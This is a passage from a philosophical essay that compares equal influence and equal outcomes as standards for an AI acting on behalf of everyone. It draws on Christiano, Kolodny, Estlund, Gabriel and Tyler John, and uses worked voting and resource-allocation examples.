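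The remaining option, which Yudkowsky prefers for animals, is to rely on people who care about those left out. It requires no list of rights, and it works if the people who would do the harm don't value it much. Suppose 100 people have equal shares, 90 of them want to own artificial minds, and the other 10 would give up everything to prevent it. If each of the 90 would drop the plan for 5% of a share, the 10 have to give up 4.5 of their 10 shares. If each wants 20%, the total is 18 shares, which is more than the 10 have. They can offer each of the 90 at most about 11% of a share.

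Even when the people who care about those left out have enough influence to protect them, they must use their own share to do it. Yudkowsky thinks this is reasonable in the case of animals, since people who don't care about animals have an equal claim to their own influence. Moret's comparison with a men-only CEV is a strong reply, because few people would think it fair if women's safety depended on sympathetic men trading away some of their influence to get the other men to agree to it.

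Fixed rights could still make permanent the kind of mistake that worries Yudkowsky. Designers could reduce this risk by letting people extend the rights to more minds as they learn which ones can suffer, but never withdraw rights already granted. If people extended the rights to something that turned out to feel nothing, they would have to keep protecting it.

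## Reasons for equal influence and reasons for equal outcomes

Someone has to decide which rights an AI must respect and how it should measure people's well-being, and many people will disagree with any decision. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, bases his case for equal influence on this kind of disagreement.

### Disagreement about what is good

Christiano starts from a principle about results, that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that requires, and their limited experience biases their judgment. Suppose an AI measures well-being by comfort, so it classes a monk who sleeps on a stone floor as badly off and sends him a mattress. If the monk thinks hardship is part of a good life, the AI's designers have put their view of his good above his own, as if his judgment counted for less.

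Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, concludes that a society should treat people as equals in a way that each can see. He calls this public equality. It requires an equal say in collective decisions, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and association, and a minimum of economic resources. The monk and his neighbours can all check that each of them has one vote, even if they never agree on how well he is doing.

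One objection is that people disagree about procedures too. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider worried that public equality was a controversial ideal that courts might impose on everybody else. Christiano answers that it is only a minimum, and that he sees broad agreement on it in today's liberal democracies. That answer is reasonable for those countries, but it is weaker for all eight billion people, because some of them think heretics shouldn't have a vote.

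The argument also favours simple procedures over complicated ones. People can see that everyone has one vote or one share, but few could see that dividing their utilities by a standard deviation had given them an equal say. They would have to trust the AI's measurements, much as they would if it aimed at equal outcomes.

Christiano thinks an equal say is especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. An AI that determined how everyone lives would probably give all of humanity such stakes. But people's stakes in a single decision can still differ enormously, as in the case of the united 51%.

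### Living under somebody else's power

Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, objects to anyone being subject to another person's superior, unchecked power, however well that person uses it. A slave with a kind master may eat well and rarely be given orders, but the master can change that at any time. Kolodny thinks an equal say in politics matters because it keeps citizens from being one another's superiors or inferiors. A company that ran an AI for equal outcomes could resemble the kind master, because everyone might live equally well, but only as long as the company kept that objective.

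*Democracy and Social Equality* criticizes this kind of argument, using a series of cases to argue that political inequality is at best contingently connected with social inequality. A lifeguard, for instance, can order swimmers out of the sea without becoming their social superior. But a lifeguard's power covers one beach, his employer can dismiss him, and swimmers can go home, whereas nobody could get away from the power of an AI that controlled most of the world.

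A harder case for Kolodny's argument is an AI with an objective that nobody can change. The designers had power over everyone when they chose the objective, but afterwards no person ranks above any other, because nobody has any influence. If all that matters is that no person has more power than another, an AI that nobody can influence meets that requirement. The argument is therefore stronger against the power of the people who design or own an AI than against equal outcomes as such, unless being ruled by a machine is objectionable in the same way as being ruled by a person.

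### Agreement before the results are known

People who expect to disagree about results may still agree on a procedure if they don't yet know who will win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes two arguments of this kind.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed two problems with group decisions. A rule that requires few people's consent may leave the others with losses they never agreed to, while one that requires nearly everyone's makes the haggling take a very long time. A self-interested person would choose the rule that minimises the two combined, which would probably be fairly close to majority rule. Since AI negotiators could make haggling much faster, the same reasoning might favour a rule closer to unanimity for an AI that acts for everyone. It wouldn't support full unanimity if some people refuse every offer.

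The political scientist Douglas Rae made the other argument. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected utility. With three people whose preferences are independent, each gets the option they want 75% of the time under majority rule. The figure is 67% under random dictatorship, and 62.5% if one option is the status quo and any change needs everyone's consent.

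This advantage nearly disappears in large groups. With 101 people, majority rule gives each person what they want 54% of the time, and with eight billion, about 50.0004% of the time. In practice, people's preferences cluster, which makes majorities larger. If 70% of people are usually on the same side, somebody who didn't know their own side would expect to win 70% of the time. But when preferences cluster, people usually know which side they are on, and the 30% have little reason to agree to majority rule. Critics of Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that real societies contain groups with opposed interests whose members can guess how they will fare.

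People who don't know their own position could agree in advance on an objective for the AI instead of a procedure, so advance agreement isn't a reason to prefer procedures either. Many participants chose such an objective when Weidinger and colleagues offered them an assistant that helped the worst-off.

### Judging procedures by what they produce

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that an equal say has no value apart from its results. In *Debate*, he argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. There is evidence that it often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Black Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. It also quotes Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with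 a relatively free press.

Much of this evidence depends on politicians wanting votes. An AI doesn't need to win elections, so a vote that didn't control it would give it no reason to prevent a famine. An AI that aimed at equal outcomes would already have that reason. Arneson's view therefore supports equal influence over an AI only if people fare better when they have that influence. They might, because an AI can be bad at measuring how well people's lives are going, and people who can overrule it can correct its mistakes. If its measurements were good enough, this advantage would shrink, and voters' mistakes might do more harm.

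In discussing John Stuart Mill's theory of voting, Turner objects that defending democracy by its results gives no robust reason against denying some people the vote. Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, but he called it a "personal injustice" to deny anyone a vote. An AI makes Turner's objection more serious because it could give designers a reason to deny everyone the vote.

People who agree with Arneson can accept that conclusion and ask how much harm the alternative would do. Suppose equal votes lead an AI to adopt a worse health policy, and a thousand more people die each year than if it had acted alone. Having had an equal say does little to make up for their deaths. Anyone who values equal influence for its own sake has to decide how many deaths to accept for it. Most would probably accept some, as people do when they let adults smoke, but not an unlimited number.

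### Why not flip a coin?

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that equality alone cannot explain why democratic decisions deserve respect. If two people want different things, flipping a coin is as fair as any method of deciding between them. But hardly anyone would want a government to set taxes that way, so people must expect more than fairness from a vote.

It doesn't help to add a debate. Estlund imagines citizens who discuss a question thoroughly and then draw at random from all the options that anybody still supports. An option with one supporter has the same chance as an option with a million. The procedure is perfectly fair, but it makes no use of anything people learned from the debate. (In the three-person case, this draw gives A and B half each, which are the same odds that equal outcomes require.)

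Estlund concludes that a legitimate procedure must be fair and also better than chance at finding good decisions. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet explains how a vote could do this. If 10,000 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each is 51% likely to get it right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of 99.97% is too high.) If each voter's chance drops to 49%, the majority is wrong just as often. Real voters influence one another, so majorities are probably less reliable than the theorem implies.

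Estlund argues that reasonable people need not surrender their moral judgment to an expert, so designers can't justify an expert's rule to them just by saying that the expert knows best. He therefore resists the conclusion that an AI that was right 99% of the time should decide, although it would do better than these voters and his standard seems to favor it. In a later paper, he considers, at least for the sake of method, that the case for rule by the wise may have no good answer. Parents overrule a four-year-old who wants to play in the road, and a superintelligent AI might be further ahead of adults than adults are of children. However, grown children mostly agree with their parents that cars are dangerous, while nobody knows whether people and an AI would come to agree about how to live.

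Supporters of equal influence can also reply that a coin flip gives everyone the same influence only in the sense that nobody has any. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders discusses drawing one person's ballot at random and following it, a procedure also called random dictatorship. He calls it democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the result, though it isn't majority rule. Unlike a coin flip, a majority vote tends to select what most people think is best, and recognizing this difference requires no standard of good decisions.

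The coin flip shows that equality isn't enough, but what's missing could be influence rather than good results. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) argues that people need enough of a say in politics, and that this can justify one person, one vote without appealing to equality. If that is right, a vote worth one eight-billionth of a decision may be too little, and control over one's own home and work may matter more than a share in every decision.

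### Where the regress stops

An AI that aims at equal outcomes needs a way to measure them, and since people disagree about which measure to use, it seems fair to choose one by a fair procedure. But designers also have to choose the procedure. Many procedures treat people equally, so the natural way to choose among them is to ask which has the fairest results. That again requires a measure, so the reasoning could repeat indefinitely.

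Rawls puts neither procedures nor outcomes first. The veil of ignorance is a fair procedure for choosing principles, and the principles then govern outcomes. But he also checks the principles against people's firmest convictions, such as the injustice of slavery. If the two conflict, one can revise either the convictions or the description of the choice behind the veil until the principles and convictions fit. Rawls calls this reflective equilibrium. But a fanatic and a heretic could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree. Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anybody, since nobody actually made it.

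Dworkin's argument ultimately rests on the principle that those who govern must show equal concern for everyone they govern. He judges voting systems partly by whether they help achieve equal concern, which puts him closer to Arneson than to Christiano. His auction is a procedure that needs no measure of welfare, but he chose it because he thought equal concern required equal resources. Designers who use the auction have to accept the principle, and Dworkin would have them govern by it even if some people rejected it.

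In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone probably wouldn't persuade everyone else, and building the theory into a powerful AI could become a form of domination. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people who disagree could still regard as fair. He ends the chain of justification at the premise that people are free and equal, and describes three ways to proceed from it.

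One way to choose principles for AI is to look for those that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance on what to do with its abilities. Rights to food, shelter and health care give more guidance, but Gabriel thinks they have much less support in practice. A second way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He tentatively suggests they might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. A third is to combine everyone's views by voting or some other method, though he thinks this can fail to account for how benefits are distributed.

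The three ways can lead to different designs. For example, the veil may lead to something close to maximin, while a vote may not. Gabriel doesn't choose among them, so the regress returns when designers have to pick one. He also observes that people who agree AI should be "fair" may disagree about whether fairness applies only to processes or also to outcomes.

Each of these stopping points also leaves some people out. Estlund describes a man who rejects every law because he insists on being king, and Estlund sees no serious moral objection to overruling him. Cederborg's Bob, who thinks a powerful AI must punish heretics, is a less clear-cut case because he asks for no special position and would accept the same duty for anybody's AI. Designers who call him unreasonable are relying on a view about what may be done to heretics, and that view did not come from a neutral procedure.

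### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), Tyler John gives a practical reason to share influence. He writes for people who would like an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, to follow their own values. They may be unable to arrange this, or think it wrong. They may also see that if everyone tried, the race to build an AGI first would destroy a great deal of value. John argues that their next best aim is "deep democracy", in which the AI follows a process that is sensitive to everything each person values.

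John contrasts this with ordinary elections, in which 51% of voters can get whatever they want. He mentions quadratic voting as one attempt at his ideal. People use a limited budget of credits to vote, and casting *v* votes on one issue takes *v*² credits. Suppose everyone has 100 credits, and the 49 people under threat each spend all of theirs on 10 votes against the harm, for a total of 490. If the other 51 each spend one credit, they have 51 votes and lose. To win, each would have to spend more than about 92 credits. The minority is therefore safe only while the majority still wants other things, as is also true under equality of power.

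Deep democracy should also give everyone's values some place in the future, however unusual they are. John describes the ideal as basically equivalent to enlightened preference utilitarianism, which maximises the satisfaction of the wishes people would have on reflection. But maximising satisfaction can conflict with giving everyone's values a place. If 99 people want A and one wants B, maximising the unweighted total leaves room for B only if its supporter wants it very strongly, or if the others value each additional bit of A less than the last.

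John wants results to depend on how many people care about something and how much. His proposal therefore fits equal influence better than equal outcomes, which don't depend on how many people are on each side. The closest designs are a moral parliament with a safer fallback than the random-dictator baseline, and equal shares that people can trade. Neither is safe if "everything each person values" includes hostile preferences.

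John adds that deep democracy is a hedge in case one moral view is right and its best futures are astronomically better than the rest. Giving every view some of the resources ensures that the right one gets some. But if value is proportional to resources, a lottery among the views would do as well on average, so the hedge is useful mainly to people who are averse to risk, or as a replacement for majority rule, which might give an unpopular view nothing.

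A reader of John's post replied that a process "responsive to every single person's values" is good almost by definition, and that the phrase hides the trade-offs any actual system would have to make. The reader thought trade already serves people's different wants in fine detail, and suggested that redistributing wealth might achieve much of what John hopes for.

### Combined designs

Few of these writers would give an AI only one of the two standards. The combinations they suggest differ in which standard comes first.

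| Design | What comes first | What comes second | What a united 51% could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equal voting rule with the best results | Equal influence | Results, to choose among equal rules | Vote for the harm |
| A vote on the AI's objective | Equal influence | The results that voters choose | Choose an objective that ignores the 49% |
| A guaranteed minimum, then equal shares | Results, up to the minimum | Equal control of the rest | Spend their shares on harming others, unless rules forbid it |
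| Personal control, then votes on common matters | Each person's control of their own life | Equal votes | Pass common rules that suit only themselves |

The first is close to Estlund's view, since he wants a fair procedure that also produces good decisions. Gabriel's third way could lead to the second.

A guaranteed minimum protects people whom equal shares would leave badly off. In the earlier case, 100 people share 100 units of resources, and 99 of them get a utility of 1 from each unit while the last gets only 0.01. Maximin gave everyone a utility of about 0.5. If designers instead guarantee everyone a utility of 0.2 and divide the remaining resources equally, the hard-to-please person needs 20 units to reach the minimum and the others need 19.8 between them. That leaves about 0.6 units for each person, so the others end up with a utility of about 0.8 and the hard-to-please person with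 about 0.21.

But if that person got only 0.001 from each unit, all 100 units would bring them to 0.1. The AI couldn't meet the minimum for everyone and would need another rule to decide whom to leave below it. Designers could avoid this by guaranteeing resources or basic capabilities instead of utility, as Christiano does with his economic minimum, though some people would still fare badly.

In the last design, people control their own lives and vote on whatever they have to share. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes for governing AI are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Dworkin thought equal votes were well suited to public questions whose right answer depends on what people want, such as whether to build a sports centre or a road. For public questions whose right answer doesn't depend on what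 people want, such as whether to execute murderers, he thought a society should look for whichever procedure is most likely to give the right answer.

Somebody has to decide which matters are common. If the majority decides, it can declare a heretic's prayers a common matter and vote to ban them. Personal control takes priority over voting only if designers fix its limits before anyone votes. Christiano would fix liberal rights in advance. He thinks a vote that clearly violates them has no authority, because it destroys the equality that gave voting its authority. His example is a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, such a small wrong might not outweigh it, yet he thinks a court could be right to strike the decision down. According to the National Humanities Center's summary of his book *The Constitution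 of Equality*, he also holds that democratic authority weakens when the same minority keeps losing.

Strict priority is risky in an AI, though. Almost anything an AI does for billions of people has some tiny chance of violating someone's rights, so an AI that allowed no such chance could hardly act. Designers would have to specify how large a chance is acceptable. Gabriel warned in 2020 that guaranteeing respect for rights might also be hard in an AI trained to maximise a reward, and that the most promising methods tended to respect limits only approximately.

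Designers could add a reviewer to block decisions that violate rights, as Yudkowsky's three-stage check would block a horrible plan. Christiano judges courts with this power by how reliably they strike down violations and how reliably they let everything else pass. The second criterion matters a great deal if violations are rare. Suppose one decision in a hundred violates somebody's rights, and the reviewer blocks 95% of those but also 5% of the rest. Only about one in six of the decisions it blocks would be a real violation. In the other cases, it would overrule an equal vote without preventing a violation.
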